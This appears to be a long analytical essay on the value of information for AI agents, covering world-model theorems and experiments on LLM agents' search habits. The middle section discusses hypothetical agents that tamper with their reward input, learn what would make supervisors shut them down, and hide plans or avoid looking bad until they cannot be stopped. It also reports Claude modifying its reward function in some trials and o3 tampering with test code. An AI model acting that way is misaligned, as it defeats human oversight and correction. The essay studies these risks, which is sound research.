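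- Raise the left arm, then press the button 25 times, with the door opening at most k times.
- Raise the right arm, then press the button 25 times, with the door opening more than k times.

The robot can't influence the door except by pressing the button, so the best it can do is raise the arm that goes with the likelier result. If P is 0.3, the chances are:

| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better arm |
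|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.81 | right |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.66 | right |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.49 | left |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | left |

An observer who doesn't know P can increase k one step at a time and watch for the robot to change arms. The change at k = 7 gives an estimate of 7/25, or 0.28. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely result if that result is at least half as likely as the other, so it could change arms at k = 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would lie between 0.24 and 0.32. The observer can reconstruct the whole world model from the robot's choices alone by repeating the procedure for every transition. The robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, must therefore contain this information. The theorem doesn't show that the robot uses it to plan.

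Simpler choices work too, as Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Suppose the robot must bet on whether the door will open three times in a row or stay shut ten times in a row. If P is 0.3, staying shut ten times is slightly more likely (0.028 against 0.027). In a second bet, with ten changed to eleven, opening three times is more likely (0.027 against 0.020). If the robot makes both bets correctly, its choices show that P is between 0.288 and 0.302.

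### How accurate must the model be?

Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate of P is never wrong by more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each press counts as two sub-goals (pressing the button, then getting the required result) and raising an arm counts as one, so a goal of 25 presses and one arm raise has depth 51.

| P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
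|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0 | 0.006 |

Making the goals about a hundred times deeper adds one decimal place to the guaranteed accuracy. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on deep enough goals must know the transitions well.

In the last row, the possible error is six times P, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. This rarely hurts the agent, because an event with a chance of one in a thousand has only a 2 percent chance of happening at all in 25 attempts, compared with 92 percent in 2,500. The guaranteed error becomes as small as P only at a depth of about 2,000.

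If the environment is deterministic, every P is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an error of zero at any depth above 1. The agent must then know exactly where each action leads, but deeper goals don't require it to know anything more.

Few real agents could meet the theorem's standard at great depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that chooses actions based only on the current state can't stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 on all goals as their depth grows. One reason is that small losses multiply. An agent with 99 percent of the best possible chance of achieving each of 500 sub-goals has less than 1 percent of the best possible chance of achieving them all.

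At the other extreme, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the very next step. If one button opens a door 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, the agent should press the first. It should do the same if the figures were 9 and 8 percent. If both buttons work equally well, either choice is optimal, however likely they are to work. We therefore can't use the agent's choices to bound any single transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

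### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. Their agents moved at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from this experience, and used it to plan. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

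Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals at an average failure rate of 0.04. As that depth increased, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the depth, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. For agents with 500 steps of experience, raising the maximum depth of the goals used to recover the model from 10 to 600 reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.155. For agents with 10,000 steps, it reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.031. Deeper goals helped little with the least experienced agents, probably because these agents had poor models to begin with.

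All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only that an agent do well on average over the tested goals.

The experiment supports the link between knowledge and competence, but it doesn't show that agents with deep goals seek more knowledge, because these agents learned from random movement and never decided what to find out.

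### Agents that randomise or can't see where they are

The original proof covers only agents that don't randomise. Cifuentes extends it to those that do, provided the failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this limit because a robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the door.

The extension also covers agents that see only part of their environment, even those to which all states look the same, because the test goals have no deadline. A robot moving at random in complete darkness will eventually press the button 25 times, and no plan would improve its chance of success. It needs knowledge only to decide which arm to raise at the start.

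Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It can also fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, if everything always looks the same, an agent with such goals can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

### One long goal can require very little

A goal can be very deep without requiring much knowledge. Suppose a night watchman has to walk from a gate to a tower and back a million times. Each arrival is a sub-goal, so the depth is two million. If there is no deadline, the watchman can wander at random and still be certain to succeed, because a random walk eventually gets everywhere in a finite environment where every place can be reached from every other. With a deadline, the watchman would have to learn the way, but the same route works for every round. The building could have a thousand other rooms that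 the watchman never needs to enter.

This goal has no either-or choice that depends on a probability. The theorem assumes competence across a whole set of goals, including ones that test each transition, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is good only at this goal.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for a single goal reveals about the environment. Their agent collects rewards that depend on the state it is in. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly

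S × log₂ A bits

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For an environment as large as the one in the experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A full model of such an environment contains 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits is far less than one bit for each.

Identifying the best policy takes S × log₂ A bits, whether the agent adds up rewards over a limited number of steps, discounts later rewards, or maximises its average reward forever. A policy assigns one of A actions to each of S states, so there are Aˢ possible policies. Each is equally likely to be the best, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that favours one policy into an equally likely environment that favours another. A longer horizon can change which policy is best without changing the number of possible policies.

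However, the 46 bits measure what the finished policy contains, which may be much less than the agent had to find out in order to choose it. If two actions are almost equally good, the agent may need thousands of trials to tell which is better, although the answer takes only one bit to record.

### Many goals require more

The best action in a given state can differ from one goal to another. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a second goal can therefore add up to 46 bits of information to the agent's policies, and so can a third. To recover the full model, Richens and colleagues don't need the agent to be good at every possible goal. They need about one goal per attempt for each transition, so with 25 attempts and 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, they need about 50,000 goals.

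If the goals test only some of the transitions, the agent needs to know only those. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The questions also determine how exact the knowledge must be. An agent that must bet on whether an event will happen needs to know only whether the event's probability is above one half, so it can make the same bet at 0.6 as at 0.9. Now suppose the agent makes ten choices, each between betting on the event and betting on a lottery with known odds, and the ten lotteries' odds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that always makes the better choice must know the event's probability to within 0.05. More varied questions about a single event can therefore require a more accurate estimate, even if no goal becomes deeper.

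*World Models in Pieces* also describes an agent that was competent in only part of a 625-state maze. The researchers first identified transitions whose probabilities could be accurately inferred from the agent's choices. This check requires knowing the true probabilities or having good estimates of them. When they put a key and a door at places that passed the check, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route. When they put a pen and paper at places that failed, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An agent that only ever has to open the door doesn't need to know the rest of the maze.

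Knowing less can even make planning easier. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that an agent competent at a limited set of actions must have an accurate model of those actions, which may be a small part of a full model. If a task requires a particular sequence of five actions and the agent considers 100 actions at each step, it needs ten billion random tries on average. If it considers only ten relevant actions, it needs 100,000. The agent will never succeed if a necessary action is missing from the ten, so the paper's method sometimes tries others.

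In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to move three blocks close together, with a language model predicting the results of its actions. When the arm considered every action, its search found no solution within the four simulations allowed. When the language model first narrowed the choice to actions that were possible in the current state, the arm needed 2.75 simulations on average and finished the task in five steps. These results are averages over only four runs, and they concern how an agent searches for a plan rather than how much it needs to learn. But they show that predicting the results of every action can hinder planning when time is short.

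### Does the agent have to go and find out?

The theorem implies that an agent that succeeds must have knowledge of the world, wherever that knowledge came from. A designer might have built it in, or the agent might have got it from training data, without the agent ever looking for it.

The test goals also require the robot to raise an arm before it has pressed the button. If it could practise first, it could start out knowing nothing about the door and still choose well. An agent that can practise can therefore wait for a goal and then learn only what that goal requires. Only an agent that must succeed at unannounced goals on the first try needs the knowledge in advance. Even that agent might accept some failures if the benefit of learning each further fact would not justify the effort.

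Richens and colleagues expect that agents in environments too complex to model beforehand will have to do some of their learning while pursuing their goals. Such an agent learns more as it pursues goals in new parts of the environment, but if the environment is finite and unchanging, it will eventually have no new transitions left to learn.

### Breadth and depth

In such an environment, the breadth of the goals determines how many transition probabilities the agent has to know, and their depth largely determines how accurately it has to know them. With 20 states and 5 actions, broadening the goals can raise the number from none to at most 1,900. If some transitions are random, the required accuracy increases without limit as the goals get deeper. By the theorem's formula, goals a hundred times as deep require one more decimal place for each probability, which adds about 3.3 bits per probability,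 or 6,300 bits for the whole model.

The amount of practice grows much faster because ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many trials, as it does when comparing two nearly equal bandit arms. An agent whose world model is tested at greater and greater depth therefore has a reason to keep practising even after it has seen everything in its environment. It can stop if its goals have a fixed depth and an acceptable failure rate.

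The breadth of an agent's goals matters more as the environment gets larger. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, a full model has about five million independent probabilities. A model of a regular environment may need far fewer numbers, since a single rule can cover many transitions. In either case, an agent with narrow goals could ignore most of the model.

Even a perfect model of the transitions leaves out some facts about the environment. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the same moment. An agent can predict the result of each of its actions without knowing whether one of the two triggers the other, or which. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for all the goals in their theorem without this kind of causal knowledge. The agent would need it if someone changed the environment, for example by removing the lamp.

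## What changes when the task is to influence the world?

An agent that has to reduce a town's water use, cure a disease or win an election must act through people who notice what it does and respond. Their responses can change the probabilities the agent faces, whereas the theorem on world models assumes that these never change, and a bandit's levers pay out at the same rates whoever pulls them.

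Suppose such an agent can choose a cautious plan that returns 6 or a bold plan that returns 10 if its supervisors allow it and 0 if they stop it. The agent considers these two outcomes equally likely. The numbers are the same as for the two machines with ten steps, so finding out beforehand what the supervisors will do is worth 2 to the agent. The agent therefore has as much reason to learn what the supervisors would notice, and what would make them switch it off, as it had to learn a machine's payout.

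Unlike in the bandit problems, the agent can also try to influence the supervisors' decision. If it can make sure that they allow the bold plan, its return rises from 6 to 10. That gain of 4 is twice what it gets from knowing their decision. The gain is the same whether the agent gives them good reasons or hides the plan from them. Tarsney counts information, like resources, as something that increases an agent's power to achieve its goals. Information about the supervisors can help the agent both choose a plan and change their minds.

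The agent could often ask its supervisors, which takes little effort but reveals that it is considering the bold plan. If this makes them more likely to forbid the plan, Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only information that the agent can get without such a drawback.

### Experiments with side effects

An agent that pulls a lever to learn about it loses only the reward it could have earned elsewhere. Experiments on the world can also harm people. In Russell's cancer example, which Thorstad quotes from a 2019 book, the AI gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test its compounds. It has to work fast because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds.

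This AI seeks knowledge only to find a cure, so it has no reason to continue the trials once it has one. The harm comes from an objective that counts only the time until a cure and gives no weight to the tumours.

Suppose the objective counted cancer deaths instead. Cancer kills one person every 3.5 seconds, or about 9 million a year, so trials that brought the cure ten years sooner would prevent about 90 million deaths. With 8 billion people taking part, the AI would reject the trials if it expected the tumours to kill more than about 1.1 percent of them. If it expected fewer deaths, it would go ahead, because the objective still leaves out pain and fear.

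Designers could try to make the agent's objective account for the harms it leaves out. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, study the harm that learning agents can do to others in a shared environment. They note that in 2018 Everitt and others listed measuring such harm as an open problem.

Thorstad replies to Russell that a highly capable AI may not need anyone to list every harm it should avoid. He accepts that an objective can go badly wrong if designers have to reduce it to a simple rule, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos. But language models already understand a good deal of morality, which makes them much less likely to exploit gaps in an instruction. When GPT-4o refused to induce the tumours, it described its goal as ending suffering and saving lives, although Thorstad's instruction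 mentioned neither.

This is a good reply to the idea that a capable AI would follow the instruction literally because it didn't understand what people wanted. But an AI can understand what people want and still act on a different objective that its training rewarded. Thorstad grants that such errors may happen and go undetected, but sees no good argument that they will be large enough to lead an AI to disempower humanity.

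Giving every human being tumours is also an easy case, because the harm is obvious. An AI that would never consider doing that might still test two versions of a letter on a million households. If one person in each household spends a minute reading it, the test takes up almost two years of people's time. The AI could run thousands of these tests without any one of them looking harmful.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason not to generalise from GPT-4o to much more capable systems. It argues that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AIs always pursue somewhat wrong objectives. So far the results have mostly been harmless, and developers can usually correct the objective. But the paper proves that under certain conditions, an AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe because it is extraordinarily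 competent, while simple or random behaviour would be safe. Since the argument concerns fixed objectives, it may not apply to an AI that lets people correct its objective along the way.

### Acting on information can make it out of date

Suppose an agent has to shorten the drive to work for 1,000 commuters. The main road takes 30 minutes however many people use it. A side road takes 10 minutes when empty, and every 20 cars add a minute. The agent measures the empty side road and sends everyone there, so the drive now takes an hour. The measurement was correct when it was taken, but the agent's advice made it out of date.

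But the agent can eventually stop measuring. Every 20 cars add a minute whatever the agent advises, so once it knows this, it can calculate that it should send 200 cars down the side road, where each will save 10 minutes.

The agent needs new information if its actions also change the rule. Drivers may stop following advice that has misled them, or move house to be near the faster road. The agent is then like the one with the resetting machine, except that its actions affect how often the resets happen. It can also act to reduce how much information it needs, either by choosing plans that people respond to predictably or by taking away their choice.

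### Testing what the reward depends on

If people or instruments supply an agent's reward, the agent can also investigate what the reward depends on. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would run an experiment to find out, and that the consequences would probably be catastrophic.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a hypothetical magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, which rules out a badly chosen goal as the source of the problem. But two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera records.

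The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as humans at forming hypotheses about its environment, including about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out thinking that the box hypothesis is far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
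5. Some series of actions open to the agent would let it take control of the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent should run a test. For example, while the box shows 0.6, the agent could hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It would then receive a reward of 1 and reject the box hypothesis.

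Cohen says the two hypotheses are equally correct as long as the agent never interferes with the camera. Running the test creates the first case in which they differ. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version of the argument by Cohen and Hutter, notes that after the test it is no longer true that past rewards have always matched the box.

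The agent's decision resembles the choice between the two machines. If it carries on as before, it gets 0.6 a step. If it tests the camera hypothesis and the hypothesis is right, it can get 1 a step from now on. If the hypothesis is wrong, suppose it gets nothing during the test step and then goes back to 0.6. A long enough horizon justifies the test even if the hypothesis is unlikely. If only five steps count, including the test, the agent should run the test only if it thinks the hypothesis has more than a 23 percent chance of being right. Cohen told Hear This Idea that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way, because experiments take up a larger share of the time it cares about.

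This calculation leaves out supervisors, who might switch the agent off if they notice the test. If that would end all reward, the possible loss grows with the horizon just as the possible gain does, so a very long horizon no longer justifies a risky test. If the camera hypothesis has a 1 percent chance of being true, the agent should run the test only if the risk of a shutdown is below about 0.7 percent. At even odds, the limit rises to 25 percent. Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. He also expects it to avoid anything that looks bad until people can no longer stop it, which makes information about its supervisors even more valuable.

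The third assumption fails for some agents. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that records the wins, so the program would never use a move to test the second. An agent whose work already requires a detailed model of computers and cameras can consider the camera hypothesis by adding little to that model.

One interviewer suggested putting the paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if people signal this with a button, the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Measures like this might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption,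 but he expects agents to satisfy it unless their designers make a special effort to prevent that.

### Do trained agents want reward?

Alex Turner, whose theorem about power Thorstad criticised, objects in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents needn't want reward at all. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the robot learns to recognise trash and put it away. It may later discover what the button does, but it has no reason to press the button, because doing so puts no trash away. Knowing exactly what triggers the reward would therefore not be valuable to the robot as a way to get more reward.

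The robot might still have another use for the knowledge. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want to control the button to keep people from changing its values. If someone retrains the robot to do a different job, it will put away less trash. An agent can therefore have a reason to study and influence the people who train it even if it doesn't care about reward.

Cohen answered Turner's objection on the Hear This Idea podcast by arguing that an agent facing new tasks has to learn what counts as success from some observation. In an unfamiliar video game this could be the score, and for an assistant it could be hearing the user say "perfect". The agent can interfere with any such observation, for example by controlling what its microphone picks up. This reply is strong for an agent that takes its goal from the signal itself, but weaker for one that already has a goal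 and treats the signal as a clue, because that agent would learn nothing useful from a signal it had faked.

Turner also argues that selecting agents for something doesn't necessarily make them want it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people don't try to maximise it. Cohen says this is because evolution is slow and hasn't had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A training program, by contrast, could use a model of the world to test an agent in situations that haven't happened yet.

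In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward, without using a model to predict what those actions will do. The objection therefore doesn't cover an agent like AIXI, which explicitly plans to maximise its reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like it.

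Turner revised another part of the argument in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. The earlier essay assumed that an agent would form other goals before it knew about reward. But language models have read about reward before this kind of training starts, so the training could reinforce thoughts about it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

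As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against the view that training with reward automatically produces agents that seek it, but it is weaker evidence about the far more capable agents in Cohen's argument. Turner also warns that researchers can't reliably infer an AI's motives from its actions or written reasoning. One reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task", sometimes by tampering with the code that tests their work, and that this could become dangerous for similar reasons.

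### Which limits still hold?

Suppose an agent has gained control of what its camera sees. According to The Conversation, it would never stop trying to make its reward more secure, because it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. Eventually it would leave no energy for humans to live on. Cohen's example is an agent that reduces its risk of losing reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million.

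When the risk is one in a million, more information about threats can raise the expected return by at most about a millionth of its maximum. The value of information is therefore still bounded, but this doesn't stop the agent from inquiring, because using energy doesn't lower its return. If each inquiry lowered the return by even a hundred-thousandth of the maximum, none would be worthwhile.

The same agent's curiosity about what its reward depends on could still be satiated. Cohen says that once the agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, it has less reason to try anything new and risky, such as taking apart its own computer. Whether an agent's curiosity is satiated depends on its task. The search for a cure ends when the agent finds one, but an agent that has to protect something forever may always have new threats to investigate. An agent that has to keep people's support may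 need to keep learning as they adapt to it.

When success depends on people, a task rules out far fewer facts as irrelevant. The colour of a neighbour's door was irrelevant to the gardener, but an agent trying to win a local election might use it to guess how the neighbour will vote. The agent can still ignore facts that reveal nothing about anyone or anything it needs to influence.

The value of information doesn't limit how an agent gets that information, and this matters more when the agent can experiment on people. In Russell's example, an AI searching for a cure for cancer gives everyone tumours to test treatments, even though it needs to know only about cancer and its treatment and stops searching when it finds a cure.

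## How do current AI agents seek information on long tasks?

The agents in the theory calculate exactly what each piece of information is worth. Most current AI agents are language models that can search, ask questions or run programs before they answer. Companies train them on many kinds of tasks, but this training doesn't make them do this calculation exactly. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they often gathered too little information, and also often kept searching long after more searching stopped helping.

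### Settling too soon

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen families on three search games, each with a fixed number of tries. In one game, the model names a point between 0 and 10, learns the height of a hidden landscape there, and is scored on the greatest height it finds. The landscape has seven low hills and one that is tall but narrow. With 48 tries, a simple program that spread most of its tries over the whole range, then searched around the best point, reached 97 percent of the maximum on average. GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, reached 72 percent. In one failed run by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, only the first six tries explored the range, and the other 42 clustered around low hills.

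In another game, the model explores a tree in which some branches give high scores at first but then hardly improve. GPT-5 scored 0.58 with 36 tries and 0.77 with 60, while the simple program scored 0.94 with 36. There was no penalty for using tries within the budget, so GPT-5 had no reason to save them, but it used them badly. When the researchers split 48 tries among four separate runs of GPT-5 and kept the best result, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.94. An ideal agent could not gain from such a split, because it could make the same tries in a single run.

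Agents also settle too soon in bandit problems. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times which of two other agents to give a job to. In most of the 30 runs, it settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one, and almost never tried the other again. A standard bandit program tried both and then mostly used the better one. An ideal agent can also abandon the better option by bad luck, but with 50 rounds it should test both for longer.

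According to *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), reasoning before each choice brings models up to human levels of deliberate exploration when the payoffs are fixed, but not when they change over time. An ideal agent kept testing the resetting machine because the payoffs changed. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) likewise finds that models rarely recheck an option they have rejected.

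### Comparing agents with a computed value

Some experiments compare an agent's choices with a calculation of what the information is worth. Suppose one of three boxes holds a prize of 1, with chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent can guess at once or look inside a box first, and each look multiplies the prize by a discount factor. If the factor is 0.5, the agent should guess the first box, which wins 0.6 on average, because looking can't win more than 0.5. If the factor is 0.9, the agent should look in the first box, then in the second if the first is empty, which wins 0.864 on average.

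In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave 100 such problems to Qwen3-8B, another small model. It followed the recommended policy in 94 percent of them when the researchers supplied the chances, but in only 23 percent when they didn't. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no agent can judge whether a look is worthwhile without some estimate of the chances. But with its reasoning turned off, the model followed the policy in only 20 percent of the problems even when it was given the chances.

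The recommended policy is not quite optimal. As Ding and colleagues state it, the agent should look whenever no box's chance exceeds the discount factor. With chances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.55, the agent should therefore look first, but looking gives an expected reward of about 0.43, while guessing immediately gives 0.5. The 94 percent therefore measures agreement with a good rule, rather than with choices based on the exact value of information.

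The same model did worse when it had to estimate the chances itself. Ding and colleagues asked it factual questions and reduced the reward by 35 to 90 percent if it looked something up. It looked up answers for 98 percent of the questions without reasoning and 61 percent with reasoning. Even with reasoning, the size of the reduction still had only a weak effect on its decision.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask about the right things. In their 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or routing vehicles, a simulated user knows facts missing from the agent's records. For each missing fact, a program calculates how much even the safest plan could lose because the agent doesn't know it. This is a worst-case measure, whereas the value of information is an average, but both are zero if one plan is best whatever the fact turns out to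 be.

A fact can affect the result without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. Tang and colleagues paired many useful facts with useless ones of the same kind. In one task, the best plan depends on whether the first vehicle has to be back by 10:00, but not on whether the second has to be back by 10:40.

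Three of the four models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the useful facts and 32 to 41 percent of the useless ones. The fourth asked almost nothing. On 58 percent of the tasks, the most successful model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced a first plan that couldn't be carried out. When the researchers gave it all the facts, it planned almost perfectly, so most of its errors came from facts it had failed to find.

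Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, tested three models on puzzles in which a program can work out, after every step, which answers the evidence still allows. In one puzzle, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent has lifted two without finding it. Lifting one more would show where it is, but the models often guessed instead. On one set of games, 64 to 97 percent of the models' answers came before the evidence was sufficient.

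The models were instructed to answer only once the evidence identified the answer, so they should not have guessed, even though guessing can be the best choice when time is short. Before each action, they wrote down which answers they considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and their own list still contained several answers, they still answered in 3 to 68 percent of cases. Training that rewarded them for continuing at such points reduced this to between 0.1 and 2.2 percent. The training taught the models when to stop but not what to look for, since each step added about as much evidence as before.

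### Stopping at the first page, or never

Agents also stop too early in more realistic searches. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online stores that steer buyers towards particular products. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks, each time buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results and missing a better one on a later page. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to write its report after a single shallow pass, as soon as it had an explanation that looked defensible. On the very long exploration tasks in *UltraHorizon* (2025), some models submitted their results too early and others too late.

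*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example of an agent losing value by searching for too long. The agent had to choose one of 14 options, and each inspection reduced the net value of its choice. It found an option worth 93.29 within the first few inspections but went on to inspect all 14. The deductions totaled 134, leaving a net value of −40.71. After training, the agent stopped after eight inspections, with deductions of 27, and chose the same option for a net value of 66.29. This single example doesn't show how common the mistake is.

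Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied late stopping more systematically. They gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs, and asked them whether each result was useful. When the tool failed this way, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents kept searching on at least 93 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

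At first, the agents didn't know that they had only eight actions, or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. As far as they knew, searching carried no penalty, and under Good's theorem they had no reason to refuse information on those terms. Zhang and colleagues then told the agents both facts, deducted 0.05 points for each search, and awarded 1 point for a correct answer. Each further search was now worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least five percentage points. Three small models still waited until the last action to answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence without any prompting.

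Reasoning made Qwen3-32B give up on a failing tool sooner, even when the tool would soon have worked. When the tool failed throughout, the model answered from memory on 97 percent of questions with reasoning turned on and 11 percent with it off. When the tool started working after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered 47 percent of the questions before it saw a real result.

Long searches for hard-to-find facts also include many steps that find nothing new. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied six agents on 830 questions, using human judgments of which documents were relevant. Between 77 and 94 percent of the agents' searches turned up no new relevant document. Agents searched 1.9 to 2.9 times as long before giving wrong answers as before giving right ones. The most accurate agent answered 74 percent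 of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches per question, and the least accurate answered 38 percent correctly with a median of 33.

These figures measure what each search found, but the value of information depends on how much the agent could expect a search to help before running it. Someone who has lost their keys may have good reason to look in ten places, even if nine turn out to be empty. In 48 to 64 percent of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, the agent never found a document that contained the answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues therefore regard much of the long searching as a rational response to having found nothing, not just a failure to stop. The waste is clearer after an agent has found a document with the answer, because 58 to 74 percent of its later searches added no new evidence, though some may have helped it check its answer.

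### Do agents search more when the task is bigger?

Zhang and colleagues also doubled the limit from eight actions to 16. Three small models that knew the limit then answered on the 16th action instead of the eighth. With a failing tool, they made about twice as many searches but got no more answers right. The test didn't penalize searching, so they lost nothing by waiting. But because the questions were the same, the result shows that agents can search more when they have a higher limit, even if they don't need more information.

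In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, larger problems generally led to more questions. The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol. A loss of 0 means its first plan was the best possible, and a loss of 1 usually means the plan was impossible to carry out.

| Tasks | Questions per task | Loss when it had to ask | Loss when given every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 8.3 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
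| Hard | 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Large | 11.2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Largest (two tasks) | 15.0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

On the large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked more than three times as many questions as on the easy ones, yet it learned only 37 percent of the useful facts, and at least as large a share of the useless ones. The simulated user could send at most 15 messages, so on the two largest tasks the model may have stopped only because the conversation had reached that limit.

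How much searching is reasonable also depends on what the user wants. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a quick answer may be enough in casual conversation, while legal research requires exhaustive coverage. None of these experiments makes the goal vaguer while keeping the rest of the task the same, so they can't show whether a vague goal by itself makes current agents search more.

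### Habits from training

The way companies train agents could explain errors in both directions. If only the final answer earns a reward, the agent gets no feedback on which searches were necessary. *SAAS* (2026) reports that models trained this way search by default, because searching often helps with hard questions. In its experiment, the measured share of searching that continued after it was no longer needed rose to about 50 percent.

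The same kind of reward can also encourage guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as an answer based on evidence. In Sin and colleagues' puzzles, training on final answers lowered the models' accuracy on average.

Penalizing an agent for gathering information doesn't always solve the problem. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to read data files in unknown formats, with a penalty for each test of the format and each attempt to read the file. The trained model always ran a test first, even when attempting to read the file carried a smaller penalty than testing. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that training on bandit problems improved models' average results mainly by making them better at exploiting what they knew, without giving them a robust way to explore.

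These experiments show that rewarding an agent only for its task doesn't ensure that it will seek information the way the theory recommends. But the failures are only partly relevant to the theory itself. An agent that keeps searching after five useless results doesn't show that task-relative curiosity is endless, because an agent that calculated the value of each search might have stopped. And an agent that buys the first acceptable product while another page is still worth checking isn't satiated in the theory's sense.

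### Breaking in to learn how a test is scored

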